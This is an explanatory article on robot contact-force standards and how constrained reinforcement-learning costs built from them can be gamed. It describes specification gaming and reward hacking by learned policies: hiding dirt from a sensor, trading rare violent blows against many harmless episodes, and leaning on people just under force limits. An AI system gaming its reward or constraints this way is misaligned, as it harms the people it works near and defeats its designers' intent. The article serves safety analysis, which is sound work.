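# How learned robot policies could meet force and pressure limits and still harm people

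## What do force and pressure limits for robot contact measure?

Safety standards for industrial robots cap the force and pressure that a robot may apply to each part of a person's body. Researchers training robots with machine learning can turn those caps into numbers that the training has to keep low. A robot trained this way might stay under every cap and still hurt someone. It could spread a heavy load over more of the body, touch a person many times when the standard allows each contact on its own, or push a person over without hitting them hard. Whether learned behaviour can cause harm in these ways, and whether it has, depends first on what the caps measure.

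The learned part of such a robot is its policy, the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to raise a reward, a number that represents progress on the task, and often to keep another number, a cost, within a budget. A contact cost is one that the training program computes from the robot's contacts. Rewards and costs are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designer cares about, such as a finished job or an unhurt person. A policy can score well on a proxy without achieving what the designer wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt may learn to cover its own camera. This is called specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective or constraint in a way that defeats its purpose. It doesn't require intent, because training keeps whatever behavior scores well.

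### Power and force limiting

Most contact limits in robotics are based on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It describes four ways to keep those people safe: hand guiding, a safety stop, monitoring of speed and distance, and power and force limiting. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review from the University of Twente (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), only power and force limiting allows for physical contact. A robot in this mode may touch someone as long as the load stays under a contact limit, the highest force or pressure that the specification allows for the body region touched. The specification sets limits for 29 body locations, from the forehead to the calf.

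A contact must stay within both a force limit and a pressure limit because a load can hurt in more than one way. A narrow edge concentrates even a modest force, so the pressure limit governs corners and tools. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers, explains that force is also limited because a padded arm can overload deeper tissue while producing hardly any pressure.

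The limits also depend on how long contact lasts. In quasi-static contact, the robot presses or clamps a body part slowly or for some time, as when a gripper pins a hand to a table. In transient contact, the robot bumps a body part that can recoil, and the contact lasts less than half a second. The specification sets transient limits at about double the quasi-static ones, on the grounds that tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

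Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification gives conflicting definitions of transient and quasi-static contact. In one passage, the type depends on whether the body part can recoil, and a later passage adds how long the force lasts. Suppose a robot hits a hand that rests on a table, detects the collision and retracts within a tenth of a second. The contact is not transient, because the hand cannot recoil, but it is not quasi-static either, because the force does not persist. Nearly all current collaborative robots retract in this way, and Kirschner and colleagues worked out five ways in which an assessor could treat such a contact.

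The rules are stricter for the head and neck. The list includes pressure values for the forehead, temple and jaw muscle, but *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) reports that the specification allows no impacts to the head and neck. Under the DGUV guidance, designers should keep the robot's path away from the head even under foreseeable misuse, measure any head contact they cannot fully exclude, and never allow contact with the eyes or larynx.

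In February 2025 ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. According to Zanella and colleagues, its Annex M copied the methods and limits for both types of contact from ISO/TS 15066, so engineers can use either document. The new edition also drops the concept of a collaborative robot, on the reasoning that only an application can be safe to share with people. According to ISO's official summary (2025), the standard excludes healthcare, consumer products and service robots to which the public has access. Anyone who trains a household robot against these limits is therefore applying them outside the standard's scope.

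### Where the numbers come from

The pressure limits are based on reports of pain. In a study that ended in 2014, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a metal probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 body locations. The probe had a square face 14 mm across with rounded edges. A hand crank drove it slowly into the body part, and the test stopped at pain onset, the load at which the person first reports pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022), a later study of 40 young men, describes pain onset as the point at which a feeling of pressure turns into pain.

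The load at which people start to feel pain varies greatly from person to person, so a standard has to pick a percentile. ISO/TS 15066 uses the third quartile, as Behrens and Pliske (2019) explain in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, the final report of a research project at the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg. At that load, three quarters of the readings had already reached pain. The contact limits are therefore closer to loads that most people find slightly painful than to loads that nobody feels.

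The force limits for blunt contact rest on weaker evidence. The specification's drafters estimated them from published literature and treated them as provisional. Behrens, the Fraunhofer engineer, and co-workers tested 112 people between 2015 and 2019 to replace these estimates with measurements. They reported the results again in a 2022 journal article, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*.

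For clamping, they used the same kind of crank-driven device as in Mainz. For impacts, they built a pendulum with a body of roughly 6 or 16 kg, which swung into the volunteer at up to 1.25 metres per second. The experimenter raised the speed in small steps until the volunteer said "stop". They tested each location with two probes, the metal square used in Mainz and a foam disc 30 mm wide that represented a blunt robot surface. Straps and vacuum cushions held the body part still, and the volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense up before the impact. The project's physicians refused any test on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close by. The tests covered the remaining 28 locations and produced about 29,000 readings.

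The table compares ISO's quasi-static pressure limits with the values that Behrens and Pliske recommend for future standards. Force is in newtons (N). Ten newtons is about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.

| Body location | ISO pressure limit, quasi-static (N/cm²) | Fraunhofer pressure, quasi-static (N/cm²) | Fraunhofer pressure, transient (N/cm²) | Fraunhofer force, quasi-static (N) | Fraunhofer force, transient (N) |
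|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 170 | 100 | 130 |
| Breastbone | 120 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 110 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 190 | 180 | 470 | 140 | 250 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 80 | 160 | 160 | 220 |

Doubling the quasi-static limit is a crude way to set the transient one. In the Fraunhofer data, the transient force value is less than twice the quasi-static value at 18 of the 29 locations (the neck value is an estimate). The ratio is 1.2 at the breastbone and 2.6 at the pad of the forefinger. The journal article, which fits a statistical model to the same experiments, gives ratios from 1.1 to 2.7 for force and from 1.4 to 5.6 for pressure. If pain onset is the standard, a factor of two therefore allows too much on most of the trunk and too little on the hands.

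The pressure columns differ more. ISO allows 140 N/cm² of sustained pressure on the abdomen, while the third quartile for the Fraunhofer volunteers was 40. For transient contact, the ISO value doubles to 280, while the measured value was 50. The Fraunhofer figures for sustained pressure come from a control group of only eleven people, too few to justify preferring them on that basis alone. But the peak forces from the two laboratories agreed much better than the pressures did, and a South Korean team that repeated the Mainz test on 90 men got pressures closer to Fraunhofer's. The most likely cause of the difference is therefore the way Mainz measured or processed pressure. Neither laboratory's film sensor covered the rounded corners of the probe, and both laboratories filled the gaps by interpolation. The Fraunhofer team could not confirm that its estimates for the corners are right.

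The 2025 standards still use the older data. In *New standards for industrial robots*, Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) describe how the companion standard, ISO 10218-1, adds a class of light, slow robots that must be unable to exert more than 50 N. They justify that limit with the Mainz study, where 50 N is below the pain-onset limit for every area of the body. But in the Fraunhofer tests with the foam disc, half of the pain-onset readings at the abdomen were 35.5 N or lower.

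The limits are not reckless, because pain starts at loads well below those that cause damage. *A Statistical Model* cites early findings that bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the load at which pain begins, and no volunteer in the Fraunhofer pain tests suffered even a slight injury. But the evidence on injury is more limited than the evidence on pain. Behrens and Elkmann's preliminary slides describe a pilot study of injury to the arm and hand in three small groups, the largest of 14 people. They also report that skin inspection missed injuries that a magnetic resonance scan found. One line in the slides puts the pain thresholds above the injury thresholds, the reverse of what the later article reports.

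Physicians also screened out volunteers with relevant health conditions, and all the participants were of working age. Where sex affects pain, the article's proposed limits assume a workforce that is 70% male. The limits apply only to the exact points tested, since sensitivity changes over short distances on the skin. The clamping device recorded only force perpendicular to the skin, so the team could not examine whether dragging or shearing contact hurts at lower loads.

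### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller can do little about the force in the first hundredths of a second of a collision, but it can control the robot's speed beforehand. ISO/TS 15066 therefore converts each force limit into a maximum speed, using a simple model of two masses that meet along a line with a spring between them.

The first mass, m_R, is the robot's effective mass, the share of its mass that takes part in the collision at the contact point. The second, m_H, is the effective mass of the body part. The spring between them, with stiffness k, represents the flesh. The robot arrives at speed v while the person is at rest. As the spring compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up until both move at a common speed v_c. The compression and the force are greatest at that instant.

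Momentum does not change during the collision, which gives the common speed:

m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v_c, so v_c = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy before contact is ½ m_R v². At peak compression it is ½ (m_R + m_H) v_c². Subtracting the second from the first and substituting for v_c leaves the energy that has gone into the spring:

ΔK = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses, so the lighter partner largely decides how severe the collision is. A spring that pushes back with force F holds the energy F² / (2k). Setting this equal to ΔK, with F at its limit F_max, gives

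½ μ v_max² = F_max² / (2k), so v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The permitted speed rises in proportion to the force limit and falls with the square root of stiffness and of reduced mass. Kirschner and colleagues give the same relation in the form F = v √(μk). (Readers who consult the Twente review should know that the last form of its speed equation is a misprint: where it has the spring energy, it should have the square root of twice that energy.)

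The formula needs values for the masses and the stiffness. Under the specification, the robot's mass is taken as the load it carries plus half the mass of its moving parts. For people, the specification lists a mass and a stiffness for each body region. A hand counts as 0.6 kg and the back as 40 kg. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because the legs of a standing person cannot swing out of the way.

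Take a robot with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load, so that m_R = 12 kg, and let it bump someone on the breastbone. The DGUV guidance gives the chest a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. For the mass, the specification's 40 kg for the back serves as a stand-in, since chest and back are parts of one trunk. The force limit is the 110 N that Fraunhofer measured for a blunt impact. Then

μ = (12 × 40) / (12 + 40) = 9.2 kg

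v_max = 110 / √(9.2 × 25,000) ≈ 0.23 m/s

That is the speed of a slow hand movement. The borrowed mass has little effect on it: with the person's back against a wall, which makes m_H effectively infinite, the speed drops only to 0.20 m/s. The transient factor has a larger effect. The standard's rule would double Fraunhofer's quasi-static limit of 90 N to 180 N and permit a speed of 0.37 m/s, well above the speed at which the model predicts a force equal to the measured limit of 110 N.

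The definition of contact makes a large difference for a hand. With a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a transient limit of 250 N, the formula allows the same robot to hit a free hand at 1.2 m/s, but only at 0.26 m/s if the hand lies on a table and the assessor treats it as immovable. An assessor who follows the half-second rule and keeps the 0.6 kg mass of a free hand would allow the higher speed against the trapped hand too. The force would then be more than four times the limit, according to the model.

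The calculations depend on uncertain stiffness values. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) state in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that the specification's stiffness values came from the same literature survey as its provisional limits, and that nobody had checked them by experiment. They warn that testing robots against new limits with the old stiffness values would give wrong results and could endanger workers.

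The rule for the robot's mass is rough too, because the mass that a person meets depends on the arm's posture and on the direction of the blow. The more exact expression is

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of contact, M is the matrix of the arm's inertia at its joints, and J is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification's shortcut overstates the effective mass in some postures, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be, and understates it in others, which lets the robot move too fast. This matters for a learned robot because its policy sets the arm's posture, and therefore its effective mass.

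### What the limits leave out

Behrens and Pliske define the force that a tester compares with the limit as the highest force between the start and end of one contact, and the pressure value as the highest pressure anywhere on the contact surface during that time. In the DGUV procedure, a tester fixes a measuring device in place, with a spring that imitates the body region, and drives the robot into it. For a bump in free space, the result is the peak of the filtered signal. For clamping, the tester reads the lasting force and checks any initial spike against the short-term limit.

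Each reading covers one contact at one place on the body. A robot that nudges a worker's forearm once a shift and one that does so every two seconds can produce identical readings, and both pass. The test also doesn't record total load. If a robot leans on someone's chest, shoulder and thigh at once, the tester compares three readings with three separate limits, and no limit applies to their sum.

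The model behind the speed limit stops even earlier. In the chest example, the force peaks about 0.03 seconds after first touch, when the breastbone has been pushed in 4.4 mm. Zanella and colleagues regard only the time before that peak as relevant for safety, because the load on the tissue is greatest at the peak. That is a fair argument about the tissue, but the model does not cover where the person goes next, and it contains no motor that could keep pushing. The DGUV guidance requires that the robot not knock the operator over, but a force reading from a device bolted in place cannot show whether a standing person would have fallen.

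Standards committees have considered some of these gaps. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft technical report on contact between people and moving machines in general, sets limits that depend on how often impacts occur. It allows impacts of up to 44 N at any frequency, but stronger impacts, up to 120 N, no more than once a day for the same person. The draft excludes injuries from a fall after the contact. A related ISO draft, for a European standard with the same number, did include people who fall against their surroundings because a machine moved them. Neither rule binds robot builders today. ISO's record lists the technical report as unpublished and referred back to its committee.

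## How does a contact limit become a training cost?

A contact limit determines whether one measured collision is acceptable. Training runs a simulated robot through thousands of episodes, often a few hundred time steps each, so it requires a number for the contact at every step, a rule for combining the numbers, and a way to make the policy keep the total low. Each of these choices can lose information that the standard includes.

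### Budgets on expected cost

Researchers usually set the problem up as a constrained Markov decision process. A plain Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. The constrained version, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) explain in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, adds a cost for each step and a budget for the total. With one cost, the aim is to find the policy π that solves

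maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t] and J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t]

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, d is the budget, and E is the average over the episodes the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a contact at step 150 counts only 22% as much as the same contact at the start, although it hurts just as much.

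The Lagrangian method turns the budget into a price. The program trains the policy to raise

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C(π) − d))

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of violation. It rises while the average cost is over budget and falls once the policy is safely below. The method combines easily with standard learning algorithms. SAC-Lagrangian, for example, adds it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous movements.

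The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the cost penalty, lags behind the policy's behavior. It keeps rising while the cost exceeds its limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to that limit, and the policy then becomes more cautious than necessary. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes such overshoot and oscillation as inherent to the basic method. A policy saved during an oscillation may therefore exceed the cost limit.

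Constrained policy optimization (CPO) works out the price afresh at every update. It estimates how a small change to the policy would alter reward and cost, then takes the change with the best reward among those that stay close to the current policy and keep the predicted cost within budget. If the current policy is so far over budget that no such change exists, the update simply lowers the cost. Achiam and colleagues proved that each new policy exceeds the budget by at most

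√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the change and ε is the largest effect, at any state, that one action by the new policy would have on expected future cost. The guarantee is weaker than it looks. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is 1,400 times ε. A yes/no cost cannot add up to more than 100 at that discount, so the bound rules out nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. In the paper's simulated tasks, CPO nevertheless kept costs close to the budget throughout training, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected.

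A fixed penalty is simpler than either method. The designer multiplies the cost by a constant weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and sets no budget. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred massive costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5. Even so, much of the work on assistive robots uses fixed penalties.

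### Rare blows and harmless episodes

Lagrangian methods and CPO both constrain an average, so a policy can offset a few hard impacts with many harmless episodes. Suppose the cost of a contact is the number of newtons above 110 N, the force that the Fraunhofer tests gave for a blunt impact on the breastbone. Suppose also that each contact lasts one step, there is no discounting, and the budget is 2 N per episode.

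- Policy A bumps someone at 113 N in every episode. Its average cost is 3 N, which is over budget.
- Policy B stays under the limit in 99 episodes out of 100 and strikes someone at 300 N in the other one. Its average cost is 190 / 100 = 1.9 N, which is within budget.

The constraint rejects A and accepts B.

A budget of zero would prevent this trade in principle, because non-negative costs average zero only if they are all zero. But the Lagrangian update could then never lower λ, because J_C(π) − 0 is never negative, and each accidental breach would push the policy further toward doing nothing.

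To measure how bad the worst episodes get, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained policies with five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with hazards, then ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. The budget for average cost was 25. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times that budget. The CPO policies met the budget with a mean cost of 19, but their mean in the worst tenth was 139, and they barely did the task. The other algorithms exceeded the budget even on average, so CPO is the only clear case of policies that met the average limit despite very high costs in their worst episodes. The tasks involved no contact with people, so the results show that low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones in trained policies, but not how often a robot would hit someone.

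The same averaging happens within an episode. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that low early costs can offset high later ones. Some researchers therefore constrain each step separately. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses such constraints, so a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another.

A cost that counts only force or pressure above a limit is zero for sub-threshold contact, which stays under every limit that applies. That cost remains zero for any value of λ and fits within any budget. Whether a policy could do harm within the limits therefore depends much more on the cost function than on the training algorithm.

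### What different contact costs leave out

The table scores five patterns of contact using five common methods. The scores assume a limit of 100 N at every body region, however long the contact lasts, and time steps of 0.1 seconds.

| Contact during one episode | Count of violations (steps) | Excess over the limit, added up (N) | Peak force (N) | Summed force, over steps and regions (N) | Per-step hard limit |
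|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blow of 300 N for one step | 1 | 200 | 300 | 300 | broken |
| A press of 110 N for 20 steps | 20 | 200 | 110 | 2,200 | broken |
| 40 separate touches of 90 N, one step each | 0 | 0 | 90 | 3,600 | kept |
| One push of 90 N for 40 steps | 0 | 0 | 90 | 3,600 | kept |
| 90 N on each of three regions at once, for one step | 0 | 0 | 90 | 270 | kept |

A count of violations ignores how far a contact goes over the limit. In the table, twenty slight breaches add twenty times as much cost as one blow that could bruise. Tetteh and Fleming used navigation tasks that count violations this way, with a yes/no cost at each step. Such costs are easy to interpret because their average is the probability of a violation.

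Penalizing the excess only partly corrects this. The 300 N blow and the long press at 110 N both receive a penalty of 200, although the blow is much more likely to injure. Like the count, the excess is zero for any contact under the limit.

Peak force is the training cost closest to what a tester reads from a measuring device. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) presents a training method that similarly constrains the largest cost along a trajectory. But a peak depends on one moment at one place. Once a policy has touched someone's shoulder at 90 N, it can do so again, or for longer, or on the other shoulder too, without increasing the training cost.

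Summed force penalizes contact even below the limit, so repetition, duration and spread all raise it. For a single contact in a constant direction, multiplying the sum over time by the length of a time step gives the impulse, which equals the momentum transferred to the person. But the sum can't replace a peak limit, because the 300 N blow scores less than a tenth as much as the 40 permitted touches. The sum also gives the 40 touches and the one long push the same score.

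A per-step hard limit is the most literal translation of the standard. It forbids any step over the limit and does not penalize the others, so it permits the cases in the last three rows of the table. It is also hard to enforce. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that strict compliance at every step is impractical in a random environment, because the cost at any moment may have no upper bound. Existing methods instead aim for compliance on average at each step or with high probability.

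None of the five scores depends on contact area unless the designer replaces force with pressure, and none depends on where the person ends up. They can also miss a brief contact. In the breastbone collision worked out earlier, the force peaked 0.03 seconds after first touch, so a program that reads the force only once every tenth of a second could miss that peak.

### Contact costs in assistive robotics

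Robots that help people dress or wash have to touch them, so their designers have had to decide which contact to penalise. Erickson, Clever and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Haptic Model Predictive Control for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, chose a sum over the arm. Their robot pulled the sleeve of a hospital gown onto a person's arm. Neural networks trained on 10,800 simulated attempts predicted the force at 37 points from the fist to the upper arm, using only measurements at the gripper. Five times a second, the controller compared 28 possible movements and picked the one with the lowest value of

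0.5 × (predicted force summed over the 37 points)² − 20 × (forward motion) + 0.5 × (rotation)

The robot chose its movements from these predictions and had no separately trained policy. This cost depends only on the total force, so a light squeeze along the whole arm gets the same cost as a hard catch on the thumb if the totals match. Squaring the total keeps the cost of small loads low, so 2 N gives a cost of 2 and 10 N gives a cost of 50. The force term covers only the end of the prediction, so force does not build up in the cost over a trial.

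The controller dressed the whole arm in 98.75% of trials when it predicted 0.2 seconds ahead. When it predicted only 0.01 seconds ahead, all the candidate movements looked nearly the same, and the robot kept pulling the gown into the person's elbow until a separate 10 N cut-off stopped it. The cost function was the same in both cases, so its effectiveness depended on how far ahead the controller predicted.

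Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) released *Assistive Gym*, a set of six simulated care tasks for four commercial robots. Its reward subtracts up to seven preference costs, each with a fixed weight:

- fast movement of the gripper (0.25)
- force applied away from the place that needs help (0.01)
- force above 10 N near that place (0.05)
- food or water spilled on the person (1.0)
- food or water entering the mouth too fast (1.0)
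- force from garments (0.01)
- high pressure from large tools (0.01)

The designers gave pressure its own term to allow for large forces spread over a large area, which a robot sometimes has to apply, for example to lift a person's arm.

The arm-lifting task also shows that penalizing high pressure does not guarantee that training will find a way to avoid it. The trained policies often lifted the person's arm with the thin edge of the tool, which caused high pressure and large penalties. The best robot succeeded in 8% of trials. Training had failed to find a better way to lift the arm. This was not specification gaming, because the cost included the pressure and the policies scored badly.

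*Assistax*, a faster benchmark that Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) modelled on Assistive Gym, adds a penalty for each new contact after the first, to discourage poking. This penalty would favor the one long push over the 40 touches in the table.

A training cost for whole-body contact can limit the force at each point without limiting the total. In *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026), the reward for a humanoid robot is meant to keep the force at each pair of touching points between 5 and 50 N, and it is summed over all the pairs. Four pairs at 50 N each would put 200 N on the person, even though every pair is within its range.

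### A force limit at every step

In a series of dressing robots at Carnegie Mellon University, the limit changed between simulation and a real arm. In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in simulation, penalizing total garment force above 1,000 simulator units. They chose 1,000 because the simulated cloth starts to pass through the arm at about that force, and they warn that the units are not newtons. The threshold therefore marks where the simulation stops being realistic and has no known relation to pain onset. The policy also received a small fixed penalty whenever the gripper came within 1 cm of the arm.

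*Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) kept a policy of this kind and added a hard limit in real use, requiring the force on the person to stay below a threshold at every step. A second model, trained on 264 real dressing trials with 11 people, predicts the force that each proposed movement would cause. The robot discards movements predicted to exceed the threshold and takes the remaining one that the policy rates highest. If none is left, which happened at about 4% of steps, it takes the movement with the lowest predicted force.

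The team set the threshold at 5.4 N, based on the forces in earlier trials that had gone well. Ten new people then took part in 240 trials, a third of which used the new method. It covered 81% of the arm on average, against 71% for the policy without force predictions. The average excess over the threshold was 0.089 N, several times lower than for the two alternatives. Trials with an average that small could still include some firm pulls. A robot that exceeded the threshold in only 1% of steps, pulling at 14.3 N each time, would have the same average and stay just under the study's 15 N safety stop. The paper also plots the full distribution of forces, which is more informative and shows that most were below the threshold.

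The researchers also tried SAC-Lagrangian in simulation, with force as the cost. It covered less of the arm than the new method (52% against 74%), had a larger average excess force, and needed about 37 times as many training attempts in the environment that stood in for the real world.

This limit is stricter than those in the standards, but it applies to an estimate of the force on the arm, based on a reading at the gripper. That reading gives one net force and no contact area. If a tight sleeve squeezes the arm equally from both sides, the two forces cancel, and the gripper may register almost nothing. The method also assumes that the person holds the arm still. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) describes a similar weakness in simulations that treat people as rigid or replay recorded movements. Contact cannot bend or move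 these simulated people, so training cannot penalize the robot for either effect.

In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), Hao, Wang and colleagues dropped the assumption that the arm stays still. They retrained the policy on 192 real trials in which people moved their arms, and tested it in 264 trials with 12 people. They also replaced the filter with a penalty for excessive force, arguing that discarding high-force movements does not always help to finish the job. The new policy handles a moving person better, but task progress can outweigh the penalty.

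### ContactRL

Some reward functions encourage contact. *Learning to Assist* (2026) trains one simulated figure to support another, and gives the helper a bonus for making contact and a further reward that grows with the force. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also rewards contact, but gives more reward for a lighter touch. Its robot arm picks small objects out of a person's open palm, where some contact with the hand is hard to avoid.

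The reward has four parts:

- Reach: 500 for reaching the object, and otherwise a penalty equal to the distance from the hand.
- Safety: 0 without contact. With contact at force F, the reward is 50 − F, which is positive below the threshold of 50 N and negative above it.
- Jerk: a term meant to discourage abrupt changes between one movement and the next. (The printed formula adds it to the reward, although the text describes it as a penalty.)
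- Proximity: a term that encourages large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it.

The team trained with SAC and compared five sets of weights. With the reach term alone, 52% of simulated runs exceeded 50 N. Adding the safety term cut this to 13%. The version they chose gives safety a weight of 2 and the other terms a weight of 1. They compared it with CPO and SAC-Lagrangian over 1,000 simulated episodes:

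| Method | Success (%) | Time (s) | Mean force ± standard deviation (N) | Violations | Violation rate (%) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17 | 0.50 | 9.90 ± 14.70 | 1 | 0.20 | 931 |
| CPO | 33.33 | 0.35 | 6.09 ± 44.02 | 7 | 2.41 | 1,355 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60 | 1.08 | 14.77 ± 29.55 | 1 | 0.20 | 3,924 |

CPO had the lowest mean force and the most violations. The standard deviation of its force was seven times the mean, which suggests many gentle contacts and a few violent ones, a pattern that a constraint on the average permits. ContactRL did better on the task and matched SAC-Lagrangian on violations. The paper does not give the cost or the budget that the other two methods used, so it is hard to tell how much of ContactRL's advantage comes from its reward. The rates are also unclear, since one violation in 1,000 episodes would be 0.1%.

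The researchers then tested the policy on a real arm, with a shield that capped the arm's kinetic energy. Twelve people each took part in 30 handovers, 360 in all, with five objects in two positions. The force stayed below 10 N throughout and below 7 N in 95% of trials. These results reflect the combined effect of the policy and the shield. The participants were also told to act cautiously, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot.

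Mulkana and colleagues write that comfort also depends on impulse, contact duration and contact area, which they leave for future work. Area could matter even at such low forces, because the objects included a small screw. A 10 N force through a 5 mm² face produces a pressure of 200 N/cm², slightly more than the 190 N/cm² that ISO allows for sustained contact on the back of the non-dominant hand.

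Duration matters because the safety term scores any touch below 50 N higher than no touch, and does so at every step the contact lasts. At unit weight, a touch of 10 N earns 50 − 10 = 40 per step, one of 49 N earns 1, one of 60 N loses 10, and not touching the person earns 0. The chosen version doubles these amounts, so seven steps of contact at 10 N would earn 560, more than the 500 for reaching the object.

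This incentive is limited because an episode ends when the robot grasps the object or after 150 steps, so a policy that grasps promptly receives no further reward for touching. The paper reports no repeated or lingering contact, and an average time of half a second leaves little room for it. If a policy did delay the grasp to keep touching the hand, it would most likely do so in the 13% of simulated episodes that failed, and the paper does not describe what happened in those.

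## Why would training find harmful contact that the limits allow?

ContactRL's reward contains an incentive for extra contact, yet its authors report no lingering. An incentive in one term of a reward is not enough. Training has reason to produce harmful contact within the limits only when three conditions hold together:

- Some harm goes unmeasured, so neither the reward nor the contact cost changes when it occurs.
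- The robot can cause that harm while staying within the limits.
- The harmful behavior earns more task reward than the harmless alternative.

Suppose a kitchen robot has to get past someone who is standing in its way. It can wait until the person moves, which earns 8 points. Or it can lean on them with a steady 90 N until they step aside, which is faster and earns 10. The limit is 100 N and the contact cost counts only the newtons above it, so both behaviors cost nothing. The designer would give up 5 points to avoid the risk of a fall, so leaning is really worth 5 and waiting 8. Training never sees that risk, and it favors leaning. Removing any one condition removes the incentive:

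| Situation | Score for waiting | Score for leaning | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 8 | 10 | leaning |
| The cost includes the risk of a fall, at 5 points | 8 | 5 | waiting |
| The limit is 50 N, too little to move the person | 8 | over the limit | waiting |
| The reward ignores speed, and leaning uses 1 point of energy | 8 | 7 | waiting |

If the two scores were equal, training would have no reason to prefer either behavior, and any leaning would be an accident.

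Training can make a harmful act more common without rewarding the act itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of each action. A second trait, which did not affect the reward, became more common when it correlated positively with quality and rarer when it correlated negatively. Similarly, a robot policy rewarded for speed could come to lean on people more often if leaning tends to accompany fast work.

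When a reward leaves out a quantity, training can push that quantity to its limit if doing so raises the rest of the score even slightly. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) removed the penalty for twisting the waist from a simulated humanoid robot's reward, and the waist then stayed at its 45° stop on every step. The policy earned more reward than the corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%), so the training logs did not reveal the problem. Similarly, if each extra newton gets the kitchen robot past the person a little sooner, the best-scoring push is just under 100 N.

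The outcome also depends on which behaviors training finds. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning agent on a sensor that could not tell removed dirt from dirt under a rug. The agent covered two of the four pieces of dirt and took none to the bin. Osei then added a cost for covering dirt and for ending an episode while still holding dirt. In this gridworld, that cost exactly equals the gap between the cleaning the sensor registers and the cleaning the agent does. The retrained agent covered nothing and took two pieces to the bin. The cost removed the reason to hide dirt, but the agent also needed demonstrations of honest cleaning to discover how to clean. In an earlier version of the method, the program overwrote those demonstrations during training, and the agent's real performance fell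 back toward the original agent's.

Training can also stall on a harmful behavior that is not the best-scoring one. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which analyzes training by gradient steps, a policy can stall near a bad output that scores above its current average but below the best output. If the robot in the last row of the table currently averages 4 points, leaning, which scores 7, is a large improvement. Training may settle on leaning for a while before the robot learns to wait, and a policy saved during that time would lean on people.

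### Nearly every proxy can be gamed in principle

The kitchen example fits a definition that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave for rewards in general. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is the expected total reward. Waiting (π) has a proxy score of 8 and a true value of 8, while leaning (π′) has a proxy score of 10 and a true value of 5.

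Most proxy rewards are hackable. If a robot's policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Two reward functions are then two sets of weights on the same frequencies. Outside these two cases, some small change in the frequencies raises one total and lowers the other.

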